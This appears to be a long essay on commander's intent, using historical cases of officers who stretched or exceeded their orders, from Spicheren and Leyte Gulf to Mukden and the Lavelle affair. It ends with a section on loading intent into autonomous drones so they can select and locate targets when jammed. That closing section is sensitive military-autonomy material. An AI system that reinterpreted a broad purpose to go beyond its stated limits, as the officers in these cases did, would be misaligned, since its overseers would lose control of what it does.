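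General Georg von Kameke, who commanded one of Steinmetz's divisions, began the battle on 6 August without an order from Steinmetz. He had learned that the French had left the hills just outside Saarbrücken and concluded that they were retreating, and his corps commander let him use his own judgment. Around noon Kameke attacked the steeper heights beyond, expecting a rearguard, and found a whole French corps there. Other commanders heard the guns and marched to help him, among them Goeben and Constantin von Alvensleben, who had done the same at Königgrätz. Their troops joined the attack piecemeal as they arrived, and command changed hands several times during the afternoon. The French withdrew that evening. The Prussians had lost almost 4,900 men and the French about 4,000, and Moltke had lost his chance to encircle the French on the Saar.

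Kameke is easier to defend. He had consulted his superior, and the chance to attack a retreating enemy passes quickly, although he should have found out what was on the heights before he attacked them. Steinmetz could argue that Moltke had given him the French left flank to attack. Moltke later made the best argument for both men in his history of the war. He conceded that nobody had planned the battle, but he held that a tactical victory nearly always fits a strategic plan. This one had stopped a French corps from leaving unhurt and had put the Germans in contact with the main French forces.

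That rule is too generous, because it would excuse any unauthorised attack that succeeds. Several French divisions were within a few hours' march of Spicheren. If they had come, they might have destroyed Kameke's division before reinforcements could reach it.

The General Staff's official study rebuked Steinmetz for his hidden headquarters but was reluctant to condemn anyone else. A harsher verdict would have been awkward because the officers who marched to Kameke's aid had rescued him from a blunder through the kind of initiative that the army wanted to encourage. Sonnenberger describes the practice of field commanders in Moltke's age as "total initiative", and an army with that habit could hardly punish one general for acting on his own initiative while decorating another for doing the same.

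Moltke's orders to Steinmetz were written for two armies acting together, but a general who thinks he can win alone may not feel bound to wait for his partner. Moltke could have left him less to interpret by naming a line that First Army could not pass until Second Army was level with it, and by reserving roads for each army. After Spicheren, Moltke tightened his control and for a time sent direct orders instead of general directives. Steinmetz still launched frontal attacks at Gravelotte on 18 August, with heavy losses. In September, after more quarrels between Steinmetz and Friedrich Karl, the king removed Steinmetz from command and made him a governor in the east.

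### The panzer generals

Steinmetz had a defined part in a plan, so a reviewer could judge his actions against it. This was harder with some senior commanders in the Second World War, who cited orders "to destroy the enemy" to justify their own operations. Stahel, in *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)*, calls this justification fabricated. He writes that the panzer generals of 1940 and 1941 are the best-known examples, though others did it too.

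General Heinz Guderian's advance through France shows how a commander could stretch his instructions, although he stretched a specific permission rather than a broader statement of purpose. His corps crossed the Meuse at Sedan on 13 May 1940. His superior, General Ewald von Kleist, ordered him to halt because the tanks were outrunning the infantry who would protect their flanks. Guderian objected and on 17 May asked to give up his command. A compromise allowed him to carry out a "reconnaissance in force" as long as his headquarters stayed where it was, and he used this permission to resume his advance. He wrote in his memoirs that he ran a telephone wire from the headquarters to his forward command post so that the high command's radio monitors could not listen to his orders. He reached the Channel coast on 20 May.

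Commanders who pressed ahead did less well in the invasion of the Soviet Union. In July 1941 German forces had almost surrounded several Soviet armies near Smolensk. Guderian held on to a bridgehead further east at Yelnya, useful for an advance on Moscow, while Soviet soldiers escaped through a gap in the ring. He could argue that taking Moscow would do more to destroy the enemy than closing the ring, because the aim of destroying the enemy was broad enough to support either choice.

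These generals had a better defence than their excuses suggest. German doctrine treated inaction as worse than error, and in France the boldest commanders had been right about how quickly the enemy would collapse. Some of their superiors also wanted them to exceed their orders. On 29 June 1941 Franz Halder, chief of the Army General Staff, wrote in his diary that he hoped commanders would do the right thing without express orders, because Hitler's instructions prevented the army from issuing them. It is hard to call a departure unauthorised in the ordinary sense when a superior privately hopes for it. But the neighbouring commanders could not have known from Halder's hope what Guderian would do.

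Sigg found that senior commanders exceeded their orders far more than junior ones did. He blames ambition, rivalry, resentment of higher authority, a habit of overrating their own circumstances, and a tendency to exaggerate what an attack could achieve. He found this last tendency in every operation he examined. He suggests that a "cavalry" or "tank mentality" may also lie behind this conduct, but thinks the question deserves more research.

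Stahel, who wrote a study of four panzer generals, thinks Sigg's instinct is broadly sound but incomplete, because many more German generals came from the infantry, the artillery and smaller branches. He thinks the whole army was highly aggressive, to varying degrees, and that its commanders argued bitterly about how to conduct operations. The panzer generals competed with one another for scarce resources, promotions, medals and public recognition, and openly attacked their rivals in reports to higher command. An officer in that position has a strong reason to interpret his orders in whatever way puts his own troops in front.

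But character may not explain the whole gap between senior and junior officers. Sigg's divisional cases come mostly from defensive fighting, in which a captain has fewer chances to go off in pursuit of the enemy. The captain's superiors were also close by, leading from the front and listening on the radio, whereas an army commander might be hundreds of kilometres from anyone who could stop him. Some of the junior officers might have behaved the same way if they had been as far from their superiors and had commanded the same tanks.

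"Destroy the enemy" does not specify a place, a time or a point at which to stop. A superior who uses it has to add the result he wants from each army, such as a closed ring by a certain date, and say which result comes first if an army cannot achieve both. German supervision also swung between extremes, and a subordinate could not work out what mattered most from either a vague aim or a rigid order. Sonnenberger describes the period as one in which an army shaped for initiative came under Hitler's detailed tactical control. In the winter of 1941–42 Field Marshal Günther von Kluge, commanding Army Group Centre, wavered between rigidly enforcing Hitler's halt order and allowing retreats on his own authority to avert disasters.

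### Halsey's orders at Leyte Gulf

Admiral William Halsey's case is harder to judge, because his superior had put the general aim in writing and ranked it first. In October 1944 General Douglas MacArthur's troops landed on Leyte, in the central Philippines, with two American fleets to protect them. Vice Admiral Thomas Kinkaid, who reported to MacArthur, commanded the Seventh Fleet, which landed the troops and stayed close to them. Halsey's Third Fleet, which had the fast carriers and modern battleships, was to keep the Japanese navy away. Halsey reported to Admiral Chester Nimitz. Coleman (2006) points out in *Halsey at Leyte Gulf* that the two admirals' chains of command met only at President Roosevelt.

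Nimitz's plan required Halsey to "cover and support" MacArthur's forces and to destroy enemy forces threatening the Philippines. But if a chance to destroy a large part of the Japanese navy arose, or Halsey could create one, "such destruction becomes the primary task". The British Naval Staff's *Battle for Leyte Gulf* (1947) gives this wording, as well as a provision that the two fleets' commanders would arrange the details of their cooperation between themselves.

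In *Tarnished Victory*, Drew (2009) argues that Nimitz probably added the condition because of the Battle of the Philippine Sea four months earlier. Admiral Raymond Spruance had kept his carriers near the landing beaches at Saipan, and his orders did not mention going out to destroy the enemy fleet. The Japanese lost hundreds of aircraft, but six of their nine carriers escaped. Many senior admirals thought Spruance had been too cautious, and Nimitz's deputy lobbied for his dismissal. Nimitz kept Spruance but included the new condition in the next orders he issued, first for landings at Ulithi and Palau and then for Leyte.

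Halsey needed little encouragement to put the enemy fleet first. On 28 September, the day after Nimitz issued the plan, Halsey wrote to him that destroying the fleet was "the principal task". His order to Third Fleet on 3 October also made it the primary task, according to Drew, though Nimitz's plan made it primary only if an opportunity arose. On 21 October, the day after the landing, Halsey asked MacArthur how soon the transports could leave, because covering them hampered him. He also asked Kinkaid whether the straits through the islands were clear of mines, because he was considering going through them to look for the Japanese. Nimitz reminded him of his duty to cover the landings and forbade him to send major units through the straits without permission. MacArthur called the duty to cover the landings "essential and paramount".

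### The decision to go north

The Japanese approached Leyte in three main groups. By the evening of 24 October, their position was as follows:

| Force | Main strength | Route | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern | 2 old battleships, 1 heavy cruiser and 4 destroyers, with a second group of cruisers and destroyers behind | Surigao Strait | Attack the landing area from the south |
| Centre, under Vice Admiral Kurita | 4 battleships, 8 cruisers, 10 destroyers | San Bernardino Strait | Attack the landing area from the north |
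| Northern, under Vice Admiral Ozawa | 4 carriers, 2 battleships partly converted to carriers, 3 light cruisers, 8 destroyers | Down from Japan | Draw Halsey away |

Third Fleet was stronger than all of them together. The Naval Staff counts 15 carriers with 937 aircraft, six modern battleships, 15 cruisers and 59 destroyers. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Battle of Leyte Gulf* gives the number of carriers as 17. One of Halsey's four carrier groups was away that day.

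Halsey's aircraft attacked the Centre Force from morning until late afternoon and sank the battleship *Musashi*. At about 1600 Kurita turned back west. At 1640 American search planes found Ozawa's carriers to the north. The carriers had left Japan with only 116 aircraft and had 29 on board by midnight. Halsey could not know that, and in earlier battles carriers had been the most dangerous part of the Japanese fleet.

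Halsey considered three plans: leave a force of battleships at San Bernardino Strait and take the carriers north, keep the whole fleet at the strait, or take everything north. He rejected the first because he thought it unsound to divide his fleet, and the second because it would leave Ozawa free to act. His pilots' reports had convinced him that the Centre Force was too badly damaged to win a battle, and he calculated that he could return in time to undo any harm it did. Around 2000 he ordered all three available groups north with all six battleships, leaving no ship to watch the strait.

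Kurita had already turned round again. A night search plane reported at 2005 that he was heading east towards the strait, according to the naval writer Stille. The commander of the battleships, Vice Admiral Willis Lee, signalled that Kurita was the main threat, and Halsey ignored him. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Calmness, Courage, and Efficiency* describes other warnings that did not reach Halsey. While Halsey slept, his staff dismissed a warning from one admiral. His intelligence officer was sure the Japanese were coming through, but gave up after hearing that Halsey had already overruled someone else. Vice Admiral Marc Mitscher, who commanded the carriers, twice declined to forward a proposal to leave ships behind, reasoning that Halsey had all the information.

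### Where Task Force 34 was

Kinkaid thought the strait was guarded. On the afternoon of 24 October, Halsey had signalled that a force of battleships, Task Force 34, "will be formed". He meant he would form it if Kurita came through. The message was not addressed to Kinkaid, but he intercepted it and took it for an order already in effect. Nimitz and Admiral Ernest King, the head of the Navy, read it the same way. At 2024 Halsey told Kinkaid that he was going north "with 3 groups". Kinkaid believed that Task Force 34 was a fourth group, so he assumed it was staying. He sent his own battleships south to Surigao Strait, where they destroyed almost all of the Southern Force during the night.

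Halsey did not form Task Force 34 until the early hours of 25 October, when its ships were already well on their way north with him. By then Kurita had passed through San Bernardino Strait. Shortly before 0700, off the island of Samar, he opened fire on a group of small escort carriers that Kinkaid had placed there to support the troops ashore. The carriers' few destroyers charged his battleships, and aircraft attacked with whatever weapons they had. Kurita broke off at 0925, although he still had the advantage in speed and guns.

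Halsey, meanwhile, was sinking Ozawa's carriers and growing annoyed by Kinkaid's calls for help. At 1000 Nimitz asked him where Task Force 34 was. A clerk had left meaningless padding, "the world wonders", on the end of the message, and Halsey took it as an insult. At 1115, when his battleships were 42 miles from Ozawa's force, he turned all six south and left his own carriers, with some cruisers and destroyers, to deal with Ozawa. The battleships arrived after Kurita had escaped through the strait, so they fought neither fleet.

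The battle was an overwhelming American victory. The Japanese lost 23 ships, including all four of Ozawa's carriers, while the Americans lost seven. But five of those seven sank off Samar, one of them in an air attack after Kurita had withdrawn, and hundreds of men died with them. The destroyer *Johnston* alone lost 186 of its 327 crew.

### Whether Halsey followed his orders

Halsey maintained for the rest of his life that his mission was offensive and that he had made the right choice. He wrote that his "real mistake" was turning around. The wording of Nimitz's plan gives him a strong case, because it made destroying a major part of the enemy fleet the primary task if an opportunity appeared, and one had. Drew concludes that the clause let Halsey treat the covering task as secondary. The Naval Staff thinks he trusted his pilots' claims too much, but calls the decision strategically sound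 because it kept the fleet together and gave the best chance of surprising the carriers. Stille goes further and considers the choice preordained by Halsey's orders, his intelligence and naval doctrine.

Halsey had also seen Spruance criticized for letting the enemy fleet go. Every American admiral could infer from that criticism that his superiors would rather he chased the fleet. A subordinate learns his commander's intent from reactions like these as well as from the written order. Halsey later wished that he and Spruance had swapped battles.

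The defence justifies attacking Ozawa better than it justifies leaving no ships behind. Covering the landings was still Halsey's task, even if it was secondary, and Nimitz had reminded him of it only days before. As Stille acknowledges, Halsey had enough ships to fight both forces. The clause also did not favour carriers. Kurita had the greater part of Japan's surface fleet, so Halsey could have pursued his primary task by waiting for him at the mouth of the strait. He chose the carriers because he believed Kurita was finished, and after 2005 hours he had good reason to check that belief.

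Whether this reading was too broad depends on what Nimitz would have approved. He wanted the Japanese carriers sunk and would very probably have allowed the pursuit. But he also assumed that Task Force 34 was at the strait, as his message the next morning suggests. Halsey therefore went beyond Nimitz's intent only by leaving the strait unguarded, and he may not have realised that he was exceeding that intent.

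Coleman blames the divided command more than Halsey. A single admiral over both fleets might have noticed that each was relying on the other, and Kinkaid also made unfounded assumptions. MacArthur had made matters worse by requiring Kinkaid to send his messages to Halsey through a radio station on the island of Manus, where urgent signals waited for hours. But Lee and Mitscher were in Halsey's own chain of command, and they didn't change his mind. Even under the divided command, Halsey could have prevented much of the danger by telling Kinkaid plainly that he was leaving the strait open.

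Nimitz ranked two tasks in his plan but did not state what would happen to the lower one when the higher one came into force. He could have kept the aggressive clause and added a requirement to keep a force at San Bernardino Strait that could stop battleships while transports remained in the gulf. He also had warning, since Halsey's letter of 28 September and his questions on 21 October showed which half of the plan Halsey cared about. Nimitz answered with a reminder but did not change the wording, so Halsey could still cite it three days later.

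No superior openly criticised Halsey. In private, MacArthur wanted him relieved, and Admiral William Leahy, Roosevelt's chief of staff, remarked that Halsey had "started a little war of his own".

### Signs of an expansive reading

In each of these cases the commander put a general aim ahead of a specific task. Steinmetz was supposed to act together with Second Army, Guderian to help close the ring at Smolensk, and Halsey to cover the transports. None of them could have said that his task was finished or no longer mattered. When an officer appeals to a large purpose, a reviewer can ask what happened to the specific task he was given. Alvensleben had a good answer at Königgrätz, because his army's task was to join the battle he marched towards.

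The change sometimes shows in an officer's wording before he acts. Halsey dropped the "if" when he restated his orders. A backbrief is a good place to catch this, if the commander listens for missing conditions as well as for the right purpose. He should listen more closely when the reading favours what the officer already wanted to do. Steinmetz, Guderian and Halsey were all eager to attack, and each read his orders as allowing it.

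Neighbouring forces usually suffer from this mistake. Second Army found its roads blocked, and the escort carriers off Samar had nothing between them and Kurita's battleships. An officer who has honestly weighed the wider operation will normally know who depends on him and have told them he is leaving. If he can't name them, he has probably considered only his own part of the battle.

Late, vague or missing reports are another sign, but they can have different causes. Steinmetz hid his headquarters and Guderian hid his orders, which suggests that both expected a refusal. Halsey reported promptly and concealed nothing, but three other admirals misread his words, so his vagueness is evidence of carelessness rather than bad faith. A superior or neighbour who receives a vague report should immediately ask what it means. In the early hours of 25 October, Kinkaid's chief of staff remarked that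 nobody had asked Halsey directly whether Task Force 34 was guarding the strait. Kinkaid sent the question, but it sat at Manus for more than two hours, and by the time Halsey replied, the escort carriers had already discovered that it was not.

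## When subordinates act on a purpose nobody stated

Halsey could point to a clause in Nimitz's plan. Other subordinates have acted on a purpose that no order stated, because they believed their superior wanted it but could not or would not write it down. Sometimes they were right, and a reviewer who compares their actions only with the written purpose and limits may then blame them for doing what their superior wanted.

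### The Kwantung Army

In 1931 Japan's Kwantung Army had about 10,000 soldiers in Manchuria, in north-east China. Their job was to protect Japanese people and property there, including the South Manchuria Railway. Many of the staff officers who planned the Japanese army's operations wanted the whole region. *Planning for War* (2020), a study of these officers, traces the idea to study groups they ran independently of their superiors in the 1920s. At a meeting in March 1928, the participants agreed that Japan needed complete political control of Manchuria to prepare for war with the Soviet Union.

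Three months later a member of the group, Colonel Kōmoto Daisaku, had Manchuria's ruler, the warlord Zhang Zuolin, blown up in his train. Prime Minister Tanaka Giichi obtained the emperor's permission to court-martial those responsible. The general staff objected that a trial would expose military secrets, and the army quietly retired Kōmoto instead. The army's penal code of 1881 had prescribed death for a commander who moved troops without authority and without necessity, but Kōmoto's colleagues could see that in practice an officer who carried out an unauthorised act of expansion would be retired on a pension.

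Much of the evidence about 1931 comes from *Japanese Aggression Against China*, a chapter in the judgment of the International Military Tribunal for the Far East, the Allied court that tried Japan's leaders after the Second World War. That September, the government in Tokyo wanted good relations with China. The foreign minister, Shidehara Kijūrō, heard that the Kwantung Army was planning an "incident" at Mukden and protested to the war minister, General Minami Jirō. Minami sent Major General Tatekawa Yoshitsugu to stop it.

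Tatekawa was an odd choice, because the tribunal found that he led the plot in Tokyo. He reached Mukden at 1 p.m. on 18 September and dined at an inn with Colonel Itagaki Seishirō, one of the main plotters. When he mentioned that their superiors were worried about reckless young officers, Itagaki told him not to worry and offered to hear the rest the next day. Tatekawa later told a friend that he had not wanted to interfere, had let himself be decoyed to the inn, and had listened to the firing before going to sleep. *Planning for War* says he arrived only after the attack had begun, but also concludes that he meant to let it happen.

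At about 10 p.m. an explosion damaged the railway. Itagaki and Lieutenant Colonel Ishiwara Kanji had arranged it so they could blame the Chinese. It left a 31-inch gap in one rail, according to *Strategic Disharmony* (Lucas, 1995), but the next train passed over the spot and arrived on time. At 11.30 p.m. the Japanese attacked a nearby Chinese barracks and the walled city. They had secretly set up two heavy guns in Mukden eight days earlier. When a Japanese consular official urged Itagaki to negotiate, Itagaki asked whether the consulate intended to interfere with the right of military command, and a major drew his sword. General Honjō Shigeru, the Kwantung Army's commander, accepted his staff's advice to commit all his forces.

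On 19 September the Cabinet decided not to let the fighting expand. The emperor agreed that the army should stop as soon as it was in an advantageous position, which left the army to judge when that was. Minami sent three officers to tell Honjō of the decision, and one of them, Lieutenant Colonel Hashimoto, had taken part in the plot. On 21 September, 4,000 troops crossed into Manchuria from Korea without the emperor's sanction, which the regulations required. The next day the Cabinet agreed to pay for the move, and the emperor then sanctioned it. Prime Minister Wakatsuki recalled that Minami kept showing him maps with a line that the army would not cross, and that the army crossed it almost every day.

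By March 1932 Japan had set up a puppet state in Manchuria. The army did not even reprimand Tatekawa, and Itagaki rose to full general.

### Insubordination or tacit approval

The simplest reading is that the Kwantung officers disobeyed. The government's policy was clear, and Minami had sent a general to stop them. They also behaved as if they knew they lacked permission. Lucas reports that the operations division of the general staff had approved a Kwantung Army plan to seize Manchuria in self-defence if an incident occurred. The plotters met that condition by faking an attack on their own railway, which they would not have needed to do if they had believed their superiors had authorised an invasion.

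The other reading is that the army's leaders wanted Manchuria and let their juniors take it. *Planning for War* concludes that the plotters believed the army's chiefs agreed with their general aims, and that in some cases there was a "tacit understanding". The chiefs disliked any action from below that threatened the chain of command, but gave in quickly each time. After Japan's surrender, Minami admitted that he had favoured what the Kwantung Army did. His choice of messengers suggests the same. *Japan Begins the March to Disaster* adds that the general staff secretly warned the plotters that Tatekawa was coming, and that the plotters decided to act before he could deliver his message. If so, they had friends in Tokyo but still expected the message to be a refusal.

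The officers plainly defied the Cabinet, but they were closer to carrying out an assignment from the army's own leaders, though none of those leaders would formally order it. Nesting each commander's intent within that of the level above is supposed to prevent this conflict, but in Japan it broke down at the top. The general staff had answered directly to the emperor since 1878, not to the civilian government, so an officer could treat the army's wishes as the higher intent and the Cabinet's policy as interference.

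That does not make the seizure authorised, because Minami had no right to set aside the Cabinet's policy or the rule on imperial sanction. Tacit approval means that superiors share the blame, but it does not clear Itagaki and Ishiwara. The Cabinet's later decision to pay for the troops from Korea doesn't excuse them either, since they could not have relied on it when they acted. It did show other ambitious officers that the government would pay for an unauthorised operation once it had been carried out.

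### Dokudan senkō and German teaching

Japanese manuals called a subordinate's independent action *dokudan senkō*, roughly "deciding and acting on one's own authority." The idea resembles Auftragstaktik because it has German roots. Higuchi's *「指揮の要訣」に見る陸上自衛隊の指揮の出発点* (2023), a Japanese officer's essay on how his army's principles of command developed, traces it to Major Jakob Meckel, a German who taught in Japan from 1885 to 1888.

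Meckel found that Japanese officers wrote orders that settled every detail in advance and left their subordinates little freedom. He taught them to state the enemy's situation and the outline of their own purpose, and then to leave the subordinate alone. Like Moltke, he thought war too unpredictable for detailed orders, and he added that a correction sent from the rear would be out of date by the time it arrived. He still required that the order be one the subordinate could carry out.

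Later Japanese manuals drew on this German teaching, although the army regarded its 1909 infantry manual as its own work and not a translation. The field regulations of 1900 told an officer whose order no longer fitted the situation, and who had no time to consult the superior who gave it, to choose a method that would achieve its purpose. The 1909 manual required independent action but kept it within the superior's intention. The field manual of 1914 called such action *dokudan senkō* and again forbade officers to go outside the intention of whoever gave the order.

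Higuchi does not discuss Manchuria, and the manuals he quotes would not have permitted the plot. Lucas gives *dokudan senkō* a wider meaning, "ruling from below", and treats it as giving a field army complete freedom to plan its operations. The manuals did not grant that freedom, though some officers may have come to believe they did. In 1951 former Japanese officers reviewing the old doctrine concluded that the army had praised *dokudan senkō* too much and that the wording was easy to misunderstand. They wanted to replace the term with a phrase meaning "free discretion".

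In the 1909 manual, an officer was to *sontaku*, or surmise, his superior's intention, and that word may have made the misunderstanding easier. Surmising is sensible for a captain whose radio is dead and whose order gives a purpose, but dangerous for a staff officer who thinks his general secretly wants a war. He can surmise an intention that contradicts the order and then claim to be acting within it.

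German teaching probably explains less about Manchuria than Japanese politics does. Kreitman's review of Orbach's *Curse on This Country* (2017) summarises the argument that military disobedience in Japan descended from the *shishi*, young warriors who used assassination and guerrilla warfare in the 1850s and 1860s to undermine the shogun's government in the emperor's name. Later generations admired them, and officers learned that patriotic motives could excuse disobedience. Orbach also argues that Japan copied Prussian institutions without crucial parts of them. Prussia had separate civilian and military elites, while the founders of modern Japan were both politicians and soldiers. Kreitman wonders whether the *shishi* were as distinctive as Orbach thinks, since other countries also celebrated nationalist rebels. But unlike Meckel's lessons, the *shishi* tradition explains why officers felt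 entitled to overrule a government.

### The Lavelle affair

Unlike the Kwantung officers, who had to guess at much of what their superiors wanted, the American general John Lavelle heard it from the secretary of defense. Lavelle took over the Seventh Air Force in Saigon in July 1971. The United States had stopped its general bombing of North Vietnam in 1968, but American fighters could still make "protective reaction" strikes. Under the rules of engagement, they could attack a missile or anti-aircraft gun site in the southern part of North Vietnam if it fired at an American aircraft or was "activated against" one, meaning that its radar had locked on.

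North Vietnam was preparing to invade the South, and its fighter planes had begun to threaten American B-52 bombers. In November 1971, Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird visited Saigon and spoke to Lavelle in private. According to *Lavelle, Nixon, and the White House Tapes* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, Lavelle later recalled that Laird told him to interpret the rules liberally in the field without asking Washington to interpret them, and to count on his support. Lavelle said his immediate superior, General Creighton Abrams, agreed with the advice.

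*Examining the Lavelle Affair 54 Years Later* (Clodfelter, 2026) lists other signals. Lavelle's aircraft bombed two airfields in preplanned missions on 7 and 8 November. General John Ryan, the Air Force chief of staff, later condemned these raids as violations, but at the time he complained only about the poor bombing. At a conference in Honolulu in December, an envoy from Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told commanders to apply the rules more aggressively and promised that the Joint Chiefs would not question their aiming points.

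But Lavelle also received one clear warning against breaking the rules. On 5 January 1972 he bombed a radar station at Moc Chau that had been guiding enemy fighters. The Joint Chiefs told Abrams that they sympathised, but that the raid had broken the rules and must not be repeated.

By then Lavelle had a new argument for why his pilots no longer had to wait for a warning tone. The North Vietnamese had linked their tracking radars to their missile sites, so a missile crew could switch on its own radar at the last moment and give a pilot almost no warning. Lavelle concluded that the whole system was now "activated against" any American aircraft over the North.

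On 23 January Lavelle's aircraft bombed the airfield at Dong Hoi, and a crew radioed that the enemy had not reacted. Lavelle said they could not report "no reaction", and later explained that he wanted them to report a hostile reaction by radar. His director of operations told the wing to report enemy fire instead. The report form offered only missiles, guns, small arms or enemy fighters as reactions, so the analysts picked anti-aircraft guns, and did the same after later raids. An intelligence sergeant, Lonnie Franks, wrote to his senator about the false reports, and in March the Air Force's inspector general found that Lavelle had ordered 28 unauthorised missions. Ryan relieved him of command. Lavelle retired in April, and the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 14–2 to retire him two grades lower, as a major general.

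### What Nixon had said

The White House tapes, which changed the case, record President Richard Nixon telling Laird and Moorer on 2 February 1972 that he wanted protective reaction interpreted "very, very broadly". The next day he told Ellsworth Bunker, his ambassador in Saigon, to inform Abrams that he could hit missile sites whether or not they had fired, and asked, "Who the hell's going to say that they didn't fire?" He would not issue a general authorisation, because it would leak shortly before his visit to China. From early February, accurate summaries of Lavelle's raids went up through Abrams to Laird and Nixon, and nobody complained.

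In June Nixon told his adviser Henry Kissinger that Lavelle had received "a bad rap". He recalled telling Laird to call the strikes protective reaction: "He winks, he says, 'Oh I understand.'" In public Nixon said that Lavelle had exceeded his authority and that relieving him was proper.

Officials have disagreed ever since about what this evidence proves. Laird wrote in 2007 that he had authorised Lavelle to apply the rules liberally. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Decades-long push for a general's exoneration gains new urgency* (2010), an Air Force records board found that Lavelle had sufficient authority and recommended restoring his fourth star. President Obama endorsed the request, but the Senate committee refused it in December 2010. A panel under former FBI director William Webster reported in 2015 that Lavelle had served honourably before Vietnam but that it could not say the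 same of his time there. Congress followed the panel and raised his retired rank by one grade, to lieutenant general, in its defence act for fiscal year 2025.

Clodfelter wants Lavelle's full restoration. He objects that neither the 2010 committee nor Webster's panel examined essential documents that stayed classified until late 2015, and he concludes that Lavelle broke no rules and falsified nothing. He is right that Lavelle's superiors encouraged him and then abandoned him, but the claim that Lavelle broke no rules goes too far. The first raids took place in November and January, before Nixon's recorded permission in February. By Clodfelter's figures, about 70 per cent of the disputed strikes came after that permission. To justify the rest, Lavelle had only Laird's advice, the signals from the Joint Chiefs and his own theory about radar.

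That theory was technically reasonable, but if every flight over the North counted as "activated against", the Joint Chiefs' condition excluded almost nothing. The rule that Clodfelter quotes also covered missile and gun sites, not runways. Still, Lavelle did not treat Laird's advice as permission to bomb anything he liked. He refused to bomb 60 tanks near the border because they were not air defences.

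The false reports are harder to attribute. Clodfelter writes that Lavelle did not know the form existed. Lavelle's superiors received accurate summaries by another route, and the Pentagon's general counsel doubted that anyone could prove an intent to deceive when officers were reporting the facts correctly to their superiors. But the forms were the official record, so anyone who later checked the raids against the published rules, including Congress, would have found reports of enemy fire that nobody had seen. Lavelle gave a careless instruction in a tense command post and should have made sure that his staff understood it.

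Nixon and Laird deserve more of the blame than Lavelle. They kept the published rule because changing it would have hurt them politically, and they relied on Lavelle to infer that they did not mean it. When the raids became public, they could use the written rule against him.

### Operation Iron Triangle

Lavelle's defenders eventually had a tape to support their case, but the investigators of Operation Iron Triangle, a raid in Iraq, had to rely on what soldiers remembered their officers saying. On 9 May 2006, troops from the 101st Airborne Division attacked a suspected insurgent site in Salahuddin province, north of Baghdad. They took three Iraqi men prisoner, and soldiers then shot them dead. The soldiers first claimed the prisoners had been trying to escape.

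Several soldiers said their officers had told them before the raid to kill every man of military age on the target. Some traced the instruction to the brigade commander, Colonel Michael Steele, who disputed their account.

Two soldiers pleaded guilty to murder and received 18-year sentences. Their squad leader denied ordering the killings. A court-martial acquitted him of premeditated murder in 2007 but convicted him of negligent homicide. The highest military appeals court overturned that conviction in 2011, because negligent homicide was not part of the charge he had faced. The Army reprimanded Steele but did not court-martial him.

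The dispute over the briefing could not excuse the killing of the three prisoners. Even if someone had told the soldiers to shoot every man they met on landing, these men were already captives, and no superior can authorise soldiers to kill captives. Steele's responsibility, however, depends on whose memory of the briefing was right. If he gave the instruction, he contradicted the law of war and the standing rules of engagement. If he only spoke aggressively and his soldiers took this as an instruction, he was responsible for a briefing that left them unsure whom they could shoot. The reprimand does not settle which of these happened.

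An officer could have discovered the confusion before the helicopters left by taking a few soldiers aside, one at a time, and asking what they would do if a man on the target stood still with empty hands. Wrong answers would have revealed the problem whether it came from the colonel, a captain or barracks rumour.

### Weighing signals against the written order

A reviewer who suspects a second, unstated intent has to look beyond the order to what the superior said in private, which actions he praised, and what he did with the reports he received. The superior's denial is weak evidence, because if he avoided putting the intent in writing, he probably has a reason to deny it. A subordinate's claim to have understood a hint is equally self-serving.

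It helps to ask whether the signal came before the action, reached the officer, and came from someone with the authority to change the limit. Laird's advice to Lavelle meets the first two conditions. Laird also had the authority to help change the rules, but he only told Lavelle to read them generously. Minami's sympathy for the Kwantung Army fails the third condition, whatever the plotters had heard of it. The signal also has to cover what the officer did. "Be more aggressive" might justify a larger escort and a quicker response, but it is a weak justification for bombing a runway.

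Failure to punish is the signal subordinates are most likely to misread. Officers in Manchuria could read Kōmoto's quiet retirement as approval, but the prime minister had wanted to court-martial him and had lost to the general staff. A superior may let a breach pass because he approves, because he is weak, or because he never found out. Subordinates usually can't tell which, and the ambitious ones will assume approval. The brigade commander at the river therefore has to put the crossing of the ridge on record, however glad he is about the guns.

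An officer who receives a hint can protect himself by writing down how he understands it and sending that to his superiors. Lavelle could have told Abrams and the Joint Chiefs that he read the rule as allowing strikes on any missile site while the radars were linked, and that he would act on that reading from a set date unless they objected. Laird had warned him against asking Washington for an interpretation, so the message would have annoyed people, and it might have ended the strikes. It would also have forced his superiors to either accept his reading or forbid it before he acted on it.

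## Turning intent into instructions for autonomous units

The subordinates described so far could use what they knew about war and their superiors to fill gaps in an order. Armies now want to give commander's intent to autonomous units, machines or groups of machines that choose their own actions for a time without human direction. To do that, someone has to convert a purpose, its priorities and its limits into a form a machine can use.

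### Why armies want it

Most drones still need a person to fly them, point the camera and guide the final approach, so jamming the radio link makes them useless. *Commander's Intent for Machines*, a 2025 Modern War Institute article by Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Corbett of the U.S. Army Cyber Institute, describes how armies in Ukraine have responded. Some drones now trail a fibre-optic cable that connects them to the operator. Ukraine has also reportedly fielded semi-autonomous drones that can strike despite jamming. But most autonomous systems follow a rigid mission plan and cannot change tasks unless a person intervenes.

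Drones also need too many soldiers to operate them. In October 2025 a drone ambush needed four soldiers: one to fly, one to stand guard, one to carry the equipment and one to set up antennas. Brigadier General Travis McIntosh of the 101st Airborne Division called this "the wrong math", according to Defense One's *The Army wants drones that understand 'commander's intent'* (2025). He said autonomy would start to help "when we can fly drones by command, not by pilot", and when the drones could understand commander's intent. His soldiers had built a drone for $740, but they still needed software to fly it and help decide where to drop grenades.

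At the same conference, Major General Clair Gill, the Army's top aviator, made a more modest claim. He said soldiers could already use a language model to tell a drone what to do, and the algorithms would then carry it out "in a very disciplined fashion". Such a drone follows orders well, but commander's intent is meant to guide action when an order no longer works.

The Cipher Brief's *A Path to Understanding Autonomy in Defense Technology* describes the aim as delegating control to a machine while keeping command, so that one person can direct many machines and remain responsible for all of them. It gives two one-line sample orders. The first is to find the enemy in a defined area, and the second, for places with no civilians, is to find and destroy targets there. Neither order includes the commander's reason for wanting the enemy found.

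### Corbett's preloaded tasks

Corbett proposes loading part of the intent into the drone before launch. He considers key tasks the most useful part, because they are discrete and well defined. In his example, a ground force has to find important enemy equipment and tell the artillery where it is.

Before launch, the staff lists the equipment it wants found, in order of priority, and the areas where that equipment is likely to be. The drones carry both lists. When jamming cuts the link, they fall back on the lists and fly to the marked areas in sequence. At each area, recognition software compares the camera images with the equipment list. If something matches, the drone calculates the target's grid coordinates from its own estimated position, which it can work out without GPS by tracking its movement and mapping the ground as it flies.

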